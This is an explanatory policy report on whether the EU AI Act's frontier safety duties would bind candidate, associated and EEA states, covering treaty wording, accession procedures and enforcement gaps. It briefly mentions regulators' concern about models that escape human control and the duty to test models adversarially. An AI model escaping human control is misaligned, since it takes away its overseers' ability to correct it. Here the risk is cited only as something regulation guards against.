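# How AI safety rules spread through accession and association agreements

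## Accession, association and the AI rules that could travel

The European Union's rules reach further into the national law of its 27 members than those of any other bloc. Since 2024 they have included the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. States that want to join the EU, or to sell freely into it, often adopt its laws years before they have any vote on them. Whether AI safety rules will spread in the same way depends on what these states have promised, what they get in return, and which parts of the AI Act they could sensibly copy.

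Accession is the process by which a state joins the EU. Apart from some transition periods, the state must be able to apply the whole body of EU law from the day it joins. This body of law, called the *acquis*, ranges from food hygiene to the independence of judges. Accession talks settle when and how the state will adopt the acquis, but not whether it will.

Association is looser than accession. An association agreement is a treaty that gives a non-member closer ties and market access in return for adopting some of the bloc's rules. Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia signed theirs in 2014. The Western Balkan version is called a Stabilisation and Association Agreement. Within a treaty, some clauses require more copying of the bloc's rules than others.

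Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein have a third arrangement. They belong to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends the EU's internal market and its law to them without EU membership. The EU prints "Text with EEA relevance" on acts that it expects to extend there, and the AI Act carries that label. Before the act can bind the three states, a joint committee of those states and the EU must add it to the EEA agreement.

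As an EU regulation, the AI Act is directly applicable only in member states, where it is law without any national legislation. It would apply in a new member state from the day of accession. Before then, the Act is not domestic law in a candidate country, though the national parliament can pass a similar law.

### Who stands where in late 2026

Ten states are seeking EU membership. The EU has formally accepted nine as candidates: Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Serbia, Türkiye and Ukraine. Kosovo applied in December 2022, but five EU members do not recognise it as a state, and the EU has not made it a candidate.

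The talks divide the acquis into 33 chapters, one per policy field, and group the chapters into six clusters. EEAS's *Enlargement*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service, lists them:

1. Fundamentals (courts, rights, public administration)
2. Internal market
3. Competitiveness and inclusive growth
4. Green agenda and sustainable connectivity
5. Resources, agriculture and cohesion
6. External relations

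The fundamentals cluster opens first and closes last, and two extra chapters deal with the new member's place in the EU institutions, according to the Polish Institute of International Affairs' *Ukraine and Moldova open the first EU negotiations cluster*. Negotiations on a chapter start when it opens, and the EU provisionally closes the chapter once it is satisfied.

Every major stage of accession needs the consent of all 27 governments, which the risk-analysis firm RANE considers one of the main obstacles to faster progress. Hungary held up Ukraine's negotiating clusters in a dispute over the rights of the Hungarian minority in Transcarpathia. Moldova had to wait too, although no member state opposed its progress, because the EU had linked the two countries' bids.

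On 14 July 2026 the EU held four accession conferences. Montenegro closed competition policy and the customs union, bringing its total closed chapters to 18 (EEAS, *EU and Montenegro close accession negotiations on competition policy and customs union*, 2026). Albania, which has opened all 33 chapters, closed its first three: science and research, education and culture, and external relations. Ukraine and Moldova, which had opened the fundamentals cluster on 15 June, opened the external relations cluster. That left each with four clusters to open (European Western Balkans, *Albania and Montenegro to close a total of five negotiating chapters*, 2026, published on the eve of the meetings).

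Montenegro has moved fastest since. It closed three more chapters in October, and The Brussels Times' *EU candidates accelerate, but stark contrasts persist in accession progress* (2026) put its total at 21 on 4 November. It closed the chapters on free movement of goods and food safety on 6 November, and those on taxation and regional policy on 19 November, bringing the total to 25. The New Union Post's *Montenegro inches forward in nail-biting EU negotiations* (2026) counts ten remaining, which fits if it includes the two institutional chapters. The European Commission, the EU's executive, thinks Montenegro could close the rest by the end of December if the member states agree, and work on its accession treaty is under way.

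There is less evidence from the autumn about Ukraine and Moldova. On 23 November, a headline in The New Union Post's *The month of truth for historic 2026 of EU accession is here* (2026) described both as within sight of "the finish line" in opening their remaining clusters, which suggests that some of the four clusters had opened by then. The Commission has also drawn up one-year roadmaps for Montenegro, Albania, Moldova and Ukraine. The decisions rest with the Council of the EU, which is made up of the member governments.

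The other six are a long way behind:

- **Serbia** had opened 22 chapters and closed two by the end of 2021. The Commission's November 2026 review, in the Brussels Times' account, paints a troubled picture of it.
- **Türkiye** began talks in 2005, opened 16 chapters and closed one. EU governments declared the talks at a standstill in 2018.
- **North Macedonia** held its first accession conference in July 2022. The EU then made further progress depend on a constitutional amendment to recognise the country's Bulgarian community.
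- **Bosnia and Herzegovina** got a decision in principle to open talks in March 2024, with conditions attached.
- **Georgia** became a candidate in December 2023. Its government announced in November 2024 that it would not pursue the opening of talks until 2028.
- **Kosovo** has an application on the table and no answer.

The Commission assesses digital law, including AI, mainly under chapter 10, which is part of the competitiveness cluster. Montenegro, the frontrunner for accession, provisionally closed that chapter in December 2024, four months after the AI Act entered into force and before any of its duties applied. It therefore did not have to show a working equivalent of the Act. The EU continues to monitor closed chapters and can reopen them, but the moment when it had the most leverage has passed.

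### Four ways a rule crosses a border

Political scientists usually sort the spread of laws between states into four mechanisms.

**Conditionality** makes a reward, such as money, market access or progress toward membership, depend on adopting a rule. In 2002, for example, Türkiye abolished the peacetime death penalty as part of a reform package it needed for its EU bid.

**Competition** leads a state to change its rules, without any promise or demand, because it would otherwise lose business to a state that has changed its own. Austria cut its corporate tax rate from 34 to 25 per cent in 2005, a year after neighbouring Slovakia introduced a flat 19 per cent rate.

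**Learning** means that a government looks at how a rule has worked elsewhere and concludes that it would work at home. Scottish ministers studied Ireland's 2004 workplace smoking ban before Scotland brought in its own in 2006.

Under **imitation**, governments copy what respected states do without examining how it worked, because they see it as something a modern state has. In the 1960s and 1970s, for example, many countries with hardly any scientists set up science ministries.

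Accession and association work mainly through conditionality, and the external incentives model, a standard theory of EU enlargement, is an attempt to weigh the size of the reward. The evidence is hard to interpret because a candidate that copies the AI Act may be acting on all four mechanisms at once. Its exporters want one set of rules, and its officials may like the Act or simply want to look European. A good check is to ask what the state would lose by not copying. If it would lose a payment or progress on a negotiating chapter, the accession channel explains the copying. If it would lose customers, the copying is better described as the Brussels effect, in which firms or governments outside the EU follow its rules to serve the EU market, without any treaty duty.

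### The AI Act, layer by layer

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it sorts AI by what people use it for. Article 2 covers providers, the firms that develop AI and put it on the EU market, wherever they are established (marked-up text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An American developer that sells AI in France is therefore already under the Act, whether or not Albania or Ukraine adopts it.

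The Act bans AI systems that manipulate people, exploit their vulnerabilities or score them unfairly in ways that threaten their rights. Since 2 December 2026 it has also banned systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. A provider can break the new bans without intending such output if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place.

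The largest layer of the Act's rules covers **high-risk systems**. These include AI for uses listed in an annex, such as hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI that serves as a safety component in products EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and toys. Providers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep documentation and logs, provide for human oversight, and put the system through a conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements) before selling it.

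**Transparency.** Chatbots must make clear that the user is dealing with a machine. Deepfakes need a visible label, and AI-generated content needs machine-readable marks.

A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. The European Commission's rule of thumb, given in its *General FAQ*, is that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The model's provider must draw up technical documentation, pass information to firms that build on the model, keep a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from some of these requirements.

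A general-purpose model counts as a systemic-risk model if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the marker for general-purpose models, but the provider can contest this. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The European Commission's *Article 51* also allows the threshold to be changed as the technology changes. Open-source models are not exempt from the systemic-risk rules.

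Article 55 then puts four duties on the provider of a systemic-risk model, on top of those for every general-purpose model:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them, with possible fixes, to the AI Office without undue delay;
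- keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against attack.

The provider must also notify the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk abstractly, but the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists specific risks: models that help someone cause a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear disaster, models that escape human control, and models used for cyberattacks, for harmful manipulation or in ways that endanger fundamental rights.

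Article 55 is short, and a voluntary Code of Practice provides the practical detail. Providers that follow the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance, while those that don't must show the Commission another adequate means of complying. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models, had little power to enforce these duties during their first year. Since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's alert *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office can request information and documents from a provider, obtain access to its model for evaluation, require corrective or risk-reducing measures, and impose fines. Lawfare adds that access can extend to source code. Models already on the market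 before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), was the first substantive amendment to the EU's AI Act. It is dated 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the Act's high-risk duties were due to start.

It delayed those duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The final articles on EUR-Lex, the EU's law portal, also give generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery regulation. Firms no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI,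 but they must take measures to support that understanding.

The preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and the late creation of national authorities. This matters for candidates because even existing members with large administrations had not built the supervisory systems in time. A candidate that began copying the high-risk rules in 2025 was also copying dates that no longer hold.

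The Omnibus changes only one provision in the chapter on general-purpose models, Article 56(6) on codes of practice. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result, but it can no longer approve a code by implementing act. Model providers' duties, including those in Article 55, are unchanged, as are the 10^25 threshold and the fines.

The Omnibus shifted supervision toward Brussels. The Commission already had exclusive competence over general-purpose models. The AI Office now also has sole charge of AI systems that a firm builds on its own model and of those inside very large online platforms and search engines, with exceptions that include regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts. For the systems in its charge, the Office can inspect business premises in the EU, accept binding commitments and impose penalty payments of up to 5 per cent of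 average daily turnover per day of delay. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) compares these powers with those of competition regulators.

| Layer | Applies from | Who supervises | Highest fine for a large firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025; new bans 2 December 2026 | National authorities; AI Office for the systems in its charge | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
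| High-risk systems | 2 December 2027 (listed uses); 2 August 2028 (regulated products) | National authorities; AI Office for the systems in its charge | €15 million or 3% |
| Transparency | 2 August 2026 | National authorities; AI Office for the systems in its charge | €15 million or 3% |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 | AI Office only | €15 million or 3% |
| Systemic-risk models | 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 | AI Office only | €15 million or 3% |

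The ceiling in each row is the higher of the two amounts. A separate body, the European Data Protection Supervisor, oversees AI that the EU's own institutions use.

### The part of the Act about building models

Frontier safety duties require the developer of a highly capable model to evaluate it, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. Under the AI Act, they consist of Article 55, the notification duty and the safety part of the Code of Practice. Of the Act's 113 articles, six make up the chapter on general-purpose models, and only one of those six sets out the systemic-risk duties. Eight more give the Commission its powers over model providers.

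The two layers are easy to confuse because both require providers to manage risk and report serious incidents, but the high-risk rules apply to systems and Article 55 to models. If Serbia copied the Act, a bank in Belgrade that bought a credit-scoring tool would fall under the high-risk layer, and so would the firm that sold it the tool. Article 55 would apply to neither, because neither trains a model with 10^25 operations. Few firms do, and of the five Code signatories that Lawfare names, four are American and one, Mistral AI, is French.

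A country could copy well over nine-tenths of the AI Act, apply it faithfully, and still have no frontier safety duties in its law. It could also copy those duties word for word from Article 55 and have no domestic provider to which they apply. Member states leave enforcement of Article 55 to the AI Office, whose powers rest on EU law and don't extend beyond the EU, so a candidate country that adopts the duties before joining needs another body to enforce them.

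## Find out what an EU partner is bound to adopt

Norway has a firmer duty to adopt the AI Act than Serbia, although Serbia has been negotiating EU membership since 2014 and Norway is not seeking it. The Act is not yet law even in Norway. How far a partner is bound depends on which acts its treaty or framework with the EU requires it to adopt, by when, and who can complain if it doesn't. Government speeches are a poor guide, because ministers describe almost any tie to the EU as a commitment to "align".

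### The EEA, step by step

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein belong to the European Free Trade Association (EFTA). They have their own watchdog, the EFTA Surveillance Authority (ESA), and their own EFTA Court, which do for them roughly what the Commission and the EU's Court of Justice do for member states. A new EU act reaches the three states like this:

1. The EU adopts the act and prints "Text with EEA relevance" on it if it thinks the act belongs in the agreement.
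2. Officials from the three states assess the act. They can conclude that it falls outside the agreement.
3. The two sides draft a decision that adds the act to the agreement, with any adaptations, which are binding changes to the text that let it work outside the EU.
4. The EEA Joint Committee adopts the decision. The three states have to speak "with one voice", so any one of them can hold it up.
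5. If a national parliament has to approve, the decision waits for that.
6. Each state makes the act part of its own law. Under Article 7 of the agreement it must take over a regulation "as such", with no rewriting beyond the agreed adaptations.

Once the Joint Committee's decision is in force, ESA can take a state to the EFTA Court for not carrying it out, and any person or firm can complain to ESA. Before the Joint Committee has decided, ESA has nothing to enforce, and only the EU has grounds for complaint.

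The Joint Committee's deadline is flexible. Article 102 requires it to decide "as closely as possible to the adoption" of the EU act, so that the rule can take effect everywhere at once. If the two sides cannot agree, the same article allows the related part of the agreement to be "provisionally suspended", and the three states would then lose market access in that field. The EU has kept suspension as a last resort.

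The easiest mistake is to confuse the label in step 1 with the decision in step 4. The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act did not have the label. According to Europalov's *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens*, which reproduces a Norwegian ministry's note from December 2024, the member governments added it in December 2022, and a Norwegian working group agreed with them the following autumn. The Digital Omnibus also has the label under its title (Council of the EU, 2026), but neither act is in the EEA Agreement.

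Officials leave some acts out at step 2. In the subcommittee that handled most of the work in 2024, EFTA identified 495 acts and excluded 116, according to the EEA Joint Committee's *State of Decision Making in the EEA January* (2025). You can check a particular act by searching EFTA's public database of EEA law for the number and date of a Joint Committee decision. If no decision number is listed, the act does not bind the three states.

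### Where the AI Act has got to

Norway planned to legislate quickly. In March 2025 its Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance announced, in *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* (2025), that a Norwegian AI law would take effect from late summer 2026. The minister, Karianne Tung, said Norway was "on the same starting line as the rest of the EU". The ministry chose the communications regulator, Nkom, to coordinate supervision. It consulted on a draft law from 30 June to 30 September 2025, and Norway's human rights institution (NIM) welcomed the draft in *Ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025).

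The government then missed its date. Tung now hoped to present a bill in spring 2027, depending on talks with the EU about adaptations, Digi.no reported in August (*Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter*, 2026). The Digital Omnibus had meanwhile changed the text that Norway was preparing to copy, so the government had to consult again. The second consultation opened on 30 October 2026 (Teige, *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway*, 2026). On 12 November the ministry held that the Act was still outside the EEA Agreement and that the starting date of the Norwegian law was undecided (Europalov, *KI-forordningen*, 2026).

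Iceland and Liechtenstein are not bound either, since a single Joint Committee decision covers all three states. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act's implementation, listed all three as observers on the AI Board, where national representatives advise on applying the Act. Observers can follow the discussion but have no duty to adopt anything.

Since August 2026, a company running a chatbot in Sweden has had to make clear that the chatbot is a machine, but a company running the same chatbot only in Norway has no such duty under AI law. Norwegian data protection, criminal and copyright law still apply to it. If the Norwegian company also offers the chatbot in the EU, it has to follow the AI Act there.

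### Who would supervise a model provider in Oslo?

The part of the Act on general-purpose models is the hardest to fit into the EEA, because it leaves supervision to the Commission alone. Under the EEA's two-pillar structure, EU institutions supervise firms in the EU, and EFTA institutions or national authorities supervise firms in the three EFTA states in the EEA. Norway also has a constitutional problem, because its parliament can transfer powers by a three-quarters majority, but only to an international organisation that Norway belongs to, which excludes the EU.

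A protocol to the agreement automatically transfers many of the Commission's routine tasks to the EFTA side. When a member state would have to send information to the Commission, for example, Norway sends it to ESA. But the protocol does not cover powers over companies, according to EFTA's *Guidelines for Drafting Adaptation Texts for Joint Committee Decisions* (2025), a legal note for the officials who write these decisions. If an act lets the Commission demand information from a firm, order it to change a practice or fine it, the drafters have to reassign each power expressly. If they forget to reassign the power to fine, the Commission can still fine firms in Norway, which the two-pillar structure is supposed to prevent. In recent years they have usually given that power to ESA.

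For the AI Act, the Norwegian ministry concluded in 2024 that Articles 88 to 93, on supervising model providers, would need this treatment. The list has grown since then because the Omnibus put the AI Office in sole charge of many systems that firms build on their own models.

ESA might have to take on powers like those in the Commission's procedural rules of 20 July 2026, which Europalov summarises. The Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it and, where secrecy matters, forbid the provider to log that access. It can also bring in independent experts and, in urgent cases, keep a model off the market before formally opening proceedings. ESA is a small body that mostly checks whether states have carried out EEA law, and it has no obvious means of testing a frontier model.

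One way around this is the approach used in financial regulation, where the EU's supervisory agencies prepare binding decisions about firms in the EFTA states and ESA formally adopts them. The European Commission used essentially the same approach in its draft decision on the EU's crypto-assets regulation. For AI, the AI Office could do the evaluation and ESA could formally adopt the result. This arrangement would probably take longer to agree than an ordinary decision, since the Commission had to submit the crypto-assets draft to the Council of the EU.

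Drafting ESA's powers over general-purpose models would take a lot of work and affect very few companies. According to the Norwegian ministry, Norway has few or no providers of such models. EFTA's standard wording lets ESA fine firms "established in an EFTA State", so if the drafters use it for the AI Act, ESA could not fine an American developer with customers in Norway. Nkom expects national supervision to cover these models only indirectly, for example when a company builds a language model into its own product.

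### How long the EEA usually takes

Some delay is normal. The EEA's "backlog" consists of EEA-relevant acts that the Joint Committee has not yet added to the agreement, even though their compliance date in the EU has passed. On 8 April 2026 it stood at 595 acts, down from 615 the previous October, according to the EEA Council's *Progress Report by the EEA Joint Committee* (2026). The EU compliance date had passed less than six months earlier for 214 of them, and the other 381 had waited longer.

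The Joint Committee added 557 acts in 2024 (EEA Joint Committee, 2025), so the April backlog was about a year's work. By 5 June the backlog was down to 556 (Norway's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *New legal acts incorporated into the EEA Agreement on 5 June*, 2026). Many of these acts are routine, such as those on additives in animal feed, but contested ones can take decades. In May 2026 the two sides were still discussing a 2003 EU regulation on genetically modified food.

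The Data Governance Act, an EU regulation on data sharing, is a closer comparison for the AI Act. It has applied in the EU since September 2023. The Joint Committee adopted Decision No 307/2025, which added the Data Governance Act to the agreement, after 20 November 2025, so the three states were more than two years behind. If the AI Act took as long after its general application date of 2 August 2026, it would enter the agreement in autumn 2028.

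The wait could be shorter or longer than in that one case. It could be shorter because Norway has a draft law ready and wants to move in 2027, and the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, went into the agreement within two months of applying in the EU. It could be longer because the Data Governance Act gave the Commission no power over companies comparable to its power over AI model providers, so the drafters had less to rewrite.

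The Norwegian government has concluded that its parliament must also approve any Joint Committee decision to incorporate the AI Act, because the Act requires changes to national law and new spending. On 15 April 2026 there were 26 Joint Committee decisions still waiting for such national approval after the normal six months, up from 19 the previous October.

The EU is losing patience with the backlog of EU acts. Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis called reducing it a legal obligation (EEA Council, 2026). In September 2026 a Commission official warned that the three states must do more to honour the agreement (Euractiv's *Les pays de l'EEE dans le collimateur de Bruxelles pour leur retard*). The same month Norway's foreign minister said the government wanted to start work on EU acts earlier, according to NRK's *Regjeringen vil starte arbeidet med EU-saker tidligere* (2026). This may speed up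 future acts more than the AI Act, which stalled even though Norway started work on it early.

### Candidates: everything, but only on the day they join

At the start of accession talks, the member governments adopt a negotiating framework that sets out the terms. A standard sentence in these frameworks commits the candidate to apply the acquis "as it stands at the time of accession". The candidate must therefore apply the whole AI Act, including any amendments made by the day it joins. It has to justify any transition period it asks for.

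Each chapter is screened before negotiations on it open. Commission officials explain the EU law in the chapter, then the candidate's officials show how their own law compares and when they plan to close the gaps. Member governments can set benchmarks, which are conditions for opening or closing negotiations on a chapter. The closing benchmarks for chapter 10 are the place to look for any AI requirements a country must meet before it joins. They are in the EU's common position, where the member governments state their terms for the chapter.

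A candidate country's obligations include EU laws adopted after its screening. Serbia was screened between 2013 and 2015, years before the AI Act was proposed, but it must still be able to apply the Act when it joins.

No court can order a candidate to move faster. The Commission can criticise a candidate in its yearly report, and any of the 27 governments can refuse to close a chapter. Since a 2020 reform, the EU can also reverse progress or withdraw benefits from a country that slides back on fundamentals such as the rule of law. This pressure depends on the candidate wanting to advance. Türkiye and Georgia are not currently negotiating, so the accession process doesn't give either country much reason to adopt an AI law soon.

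### The Western Balkans: a duty to try

The six Western Balkan states also have Stabilisation and Association Agreements, which already apply. Under the approximation clause in Serbia's agreement (Article 72), for example, Serbia "shall endeavour to ensure" that its existing and future laws are "gradually made compatible" with the acquis. Because the clause requires only an effort, a country that works seriously on a draft AI law for several years and does not pass it has arguably kept its promise.

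The general approximation clause required approximation to reach all the parts of the acquis that the agreement mentions by the end of a transition period. Serbia's ended in 2019, but its agreement does not mention AI law, so the deadline does not help much. A joint council of ministers and officials discusses any shortfall. The arbitration procedure in Serbia's agreement covers mainly trade and does not extend to the approximation clause.

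Zeneli and Smolica (2026), in *Pathways to Gradual Integration*, compared the EU's agreements with Albania and Ukraine and found that the Balkan type has no mechanism for updating its legal targets as EU law changes. They find it odd that the agreements with Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia contain more exact duties than the Balkan ones, since the EU designed the Balkan agreements as preparation for membership and the others as an alternative to it.

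Deadlines for Balkan countries often come from outside their agreements with the EU. A government may include an AI law in its national programme for adopting the acquis, with a target quarter, but it can change that date. The EU has also tied money to dated reforms, and a government that misses those dates can lose funding. The EU's newer promise of "gradual integration", meaning early access to parts of the single market, adds no general duty. Zeneli and Smolica describe it as a concept that none of the accession agreements regulates.

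### Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia: lists with deadlines

The association agreements of 2014 have long annexes that list individual EU acts, most with a deadline counted in years from the agreement's entry into force. Under Article 474, Ukraine "will carry out gradual approximation" of its laws to the acts in the annexes. Despite the word "gradual", the listed acts and deadlines make this obligation more definite than the Balkan wording. Ukraine is in breach if an act's deadline passes before it has aligned its laws with that act.

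The AI Act came ten years after the agreements, so it was on none of the original lists. A joint Association Council of ministers and officials from both sides can add it by amending the lists in the annexes as EU law develops. Under Moldova's and Georgia's agreements, the council "shall periodically revise and update" the annexes. The EU and Ukraine used this process in 2021 to replace the list of telecoms rules with a newer one.

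Zeneli and Smolica cite Article 463 of Ukraine's association agreement for a duty to update national law as the acquis evolves, which slightly overstates what the article does. Article 463 lets the Association Council change the annexes, and Ukraine's duty to act by a given date comes from the changed annex. For AI, the decision to look for is one that adds Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 to an annex with a deadline. Without it, Ukraine may still have good reasons to adopt an AI law, such as its accession talks, but the association agreement sets no deadline for one.

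Complaints go to the Association Council first. For trade matters, either side can ask for an arbitration panel. The EU did so over Ukraine's ban on exporting unprocessed wood, and the panel ruled in 2020. If a dispute about aligning national law with EU law under the trade part of the agreement depends on what EU law means, the panel must refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice and accept its answer. No other agreement with a candidate country gives the Court such a direct role in disputes about alignment.

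### Türkiye and Switzerland

Türkiye has had a customs union with the EU since the end of 1995, mainly for industrial goods. Under Article 54 of the decision that set it up, Turkish law "shall be harmonized as far as possible" with EU law in areas that directly affect the customs union. These include customs, competition, intellectual property and technical rules for products. Article 8 gave Türkiye five years to adopt the EU's technical rules. A joint committee handles later changes in EU law.

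The customs union does not cover services, so it largely excludes hiring tools and chatbots sold as software over the internet. The AI Act is relevant to the customs union where AI is a safety component in a toy or a lift. It is unclear whether the customs union covers general-purpose models.

Switzerland is in EFTA but outside the EEA. It deals with the EU through more than a hundred treaties, most of them static, meaning Switzerland does not have to follow when the EU changes its law. Schengen, the passport-free travel area, is the main exception. If Switzerland rejects a new Schengen act, its Schengen treaty with the EU ends unless the two sides agree otherwise.

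No treaty between Switzerland and the EU covers AI law as such. In February 2025 the Swiss government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention instead of copying the AI Act. A package of treaties negotiated with the EU by December 2024 would require Switzerland to keep up with EU law in some fields and would send disputes to arbitration. One of those fields is the mutual recognition of product checks, which could bring in some AI rules for products. The package still needs approval in Switzerland.

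| Tie | What the partner must adopt | By when | Who can complain, and where | AI Act in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEA Agreement: Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein | Acts that the Joint Committee adds, "as such" | "As closely as possible" to EU adoption; then the date in the decision | Before the decision, the EU, in the Joint Committee; afterwards anyone, to ESA, which can go to the EFTA Court | Not added; Norwegian bill planned for spring 2027 |
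| Accession framework: candidates in talks | The whole acquis | Day of accession; benchmarks can come earlier | Any member state, by withholding consent; no court | Due in full on joining |
| Stabilisation and Association Agreements: six Western Balkan states | Laws made "gradually" compatible; duty to "endeavour" | End of a transition period (Serbia: 2019); no date for newer acts | Either side, in a joint council | No dated duty |
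| Association agreements: Ukraine, Moldova, Georgia | Acts listed in the annexes | A period for each act | Either side, in the Association Council; arbitration on trade matters | Dated duty only if added to an annex |
| Customs union: Türkiye | Rules that directly affect the customs union, "as far as possible" | No general date for new acts | Either side, in joint bodies | At most, AI in industrial goods |
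| Bilateral treaties: Switzerland | What each treaty covers, mostly without later changes | Set treaty by treaty | Either side, in joint committees | No duty |

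## Ask the same question of blocs outside the EU

In February 2021, a year after leaving the EU, the United Kingdom applied to join the CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade pact, and had to show that British law complied with rules other states had already written. So blocs outside the EU also make new members accept existing rules, but few of those rules concern AI, and those that do tend to commit members to making an effort rather than achieving a result.

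### "Shall" and "shall endeavour to"

The wording of a treaty clause determines what a state must do. One article in the UK government's *UK India CETA Chapter 12 Digital Trade*, from the two countries' 2025 trade agreement, contains both a duty to do something and a duty to try. In its first paragraph, each side "shall maintain a legal framework governing electronic transactions" consistent with a UN model law. The second paragraph lists things each side "shall endeavour to" do.

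A state with no law on electronic transactions breaks the first paragraph, but a state breaks the second only if it makes no real effort to comply. The same is true of Serbia's duty to "endeavour" under its agreement with the EU.

### The UK joins the trans-Pacific pact

The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) began with 11 countries, including Japan, Canada, Australia and Vietnam. According to Collins, in *The UK's Accession to the Comprehensive Progressive Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP)*, an applicant has to meet two benchmarks. It must show how it will meet the pact's commitments and offer the highest standard of market access. Collins calls the process informal and short on detail, and it lacks anything like the EU's chapter-by-chapter benchmarks.

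The UK could not reopen the CPTPP's text. It negotiated only its own terms of entry, according to the UK government's *Draft Explanatory Memorandum*. The compliance phase began on 28 September 2021. The CPTPP (2023) accession report describes how 23 expert groups examined the UK's ability to comply, including its commitment to change domestic law where necessary. Talks on market access started in February 2022, and the members agreed the terms by consensus in July 2023.

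Parliament then passed an Act in March 2024 to close the remaining gaps. It changed the rules on government procurement, protected regional product names and performers' rights in sound recordings. It also made product-testing bodies based in other CPTPP countries eligible for approval. The UK's membership took effect that December.

CPTPP accession is therefore binding, and a country must comply by the day it joins. The existing members check compliance beforehand, and any of them can take a dispute to a panel afterwards. None of the legal changes concerned AI, because the pact has no AI article. Most of its text comes from an earlier agreement that governments signed in February 2016.

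Some experts want to update the CPTPP's e-commerce chapter. Ciuriak (2025) argues in *Updating the CPTPP Digital Economy Measures*, a report for the Canadian and Australian committees on Pacific economic cooperation, that the chapter was cutting-edge when it was new but that AI and the digital economy have since moved on. If the members added binding AI rules, later applicants would have to meet them, as the UK had to meet the procurement rules.

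### An AI article that Korea could sign without an AI law

Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) in June 2020. Unlike the CPTPP, it has an article on AI. Law Insider's *Common use of Artificial Intelligence Clause in Contracts* reproduces its wording, under which the parties "shall endeavour to promote the adoption of ethical and governance frameworks" for trusted, safe and responsible AI. They also acknowledge the benefits of aligning those frameworks internationally.

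A government could keep this promise with voluntary guidelines. The article sets no date, requires no regulator and leaves the content of a framework to each party. The preamble also affirms the parties' "inherent right to regulate", according to the *Text of the DEPA* from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry. DEPA has a procedure for disputes, but a party would struggle to win a case about a promise this loose.

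Korea was the first country to join DEPA's three founders. It applied in September 2021, and the agreement took effect for it in May 2024, when it still had no general AI law. That December, its parliament passed the AI Basic Act, which includes safety duties for developers of very large models. Despite the timing, DEPA does not appear to be the source of these rules. Korea would have lost nothing under DEPA if it had not passed the Act, and DEPA contains no duties for model developers that Korea could have copied.

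### The OECD tests applicants on AI

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has 38 member countries, most of them rich democracies. It has no single market and passes few binding rules, yet its accession process resembles the EU's more closely than the CPTPP's does. The roadmap that the OECD (2024) adopted for Indonesia sets out the steps:

1. Indonesia submits a memorandum comparing its laws and practices with every OECD legal instrument that applies to all members. Where it falls short, it proposes changes and a schedule.
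2. Twenty-six committees review their own policy fields. Each decides which changes to law Indonesia must make before the committee will finish its review.
3. Each committee that is satisfied adopts a formal opinion.
4. The OECD's Council, where all the members sit, decides unanimously whether to invite Indonesia to join.
5. After joining, Indonesia reports back to any committee that wants to keep monitoring its reforms.

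Under the roadmap, which has no fixed end date, Indonesia is expected to meet the requirements "within a reasonable time". If the OECD adopts a new instrument during the review, Indonesia has to assess itself against that too. Like the EU, the OECD holds applicants to rules that are still changing.

The Digital Policy Committee handles AI, and its criteria include policies for the responsible use of "trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". It also checks applicants against the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, revised in 2023 and 2024). OECD recommendations are not legally binding, but governments that adhere to them are expected to do their best to carry them out.

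An applicant can face more pressure over a recommendation than a member does, because a committee can withhold its opinion until the applicant's law changes. This pressure largely ends once the applicant joins, though a member that neglects the recommendation may still get an awkward report.

Costa Rica's accession to the OECD gives an idea of what this process can achieve. It took six years, from April 2015 to May 2021, and involved reviews by 22 committees (OECD, 2021). The OECD's then secretary-general said in Scoop's *OECD Countries Invite Costa Rica To Join As 38th Member* that the country's legislature had enacted more than a dozen laws as a direct result of OECD recommendations. These included major reforms of competition policy and official statistics.

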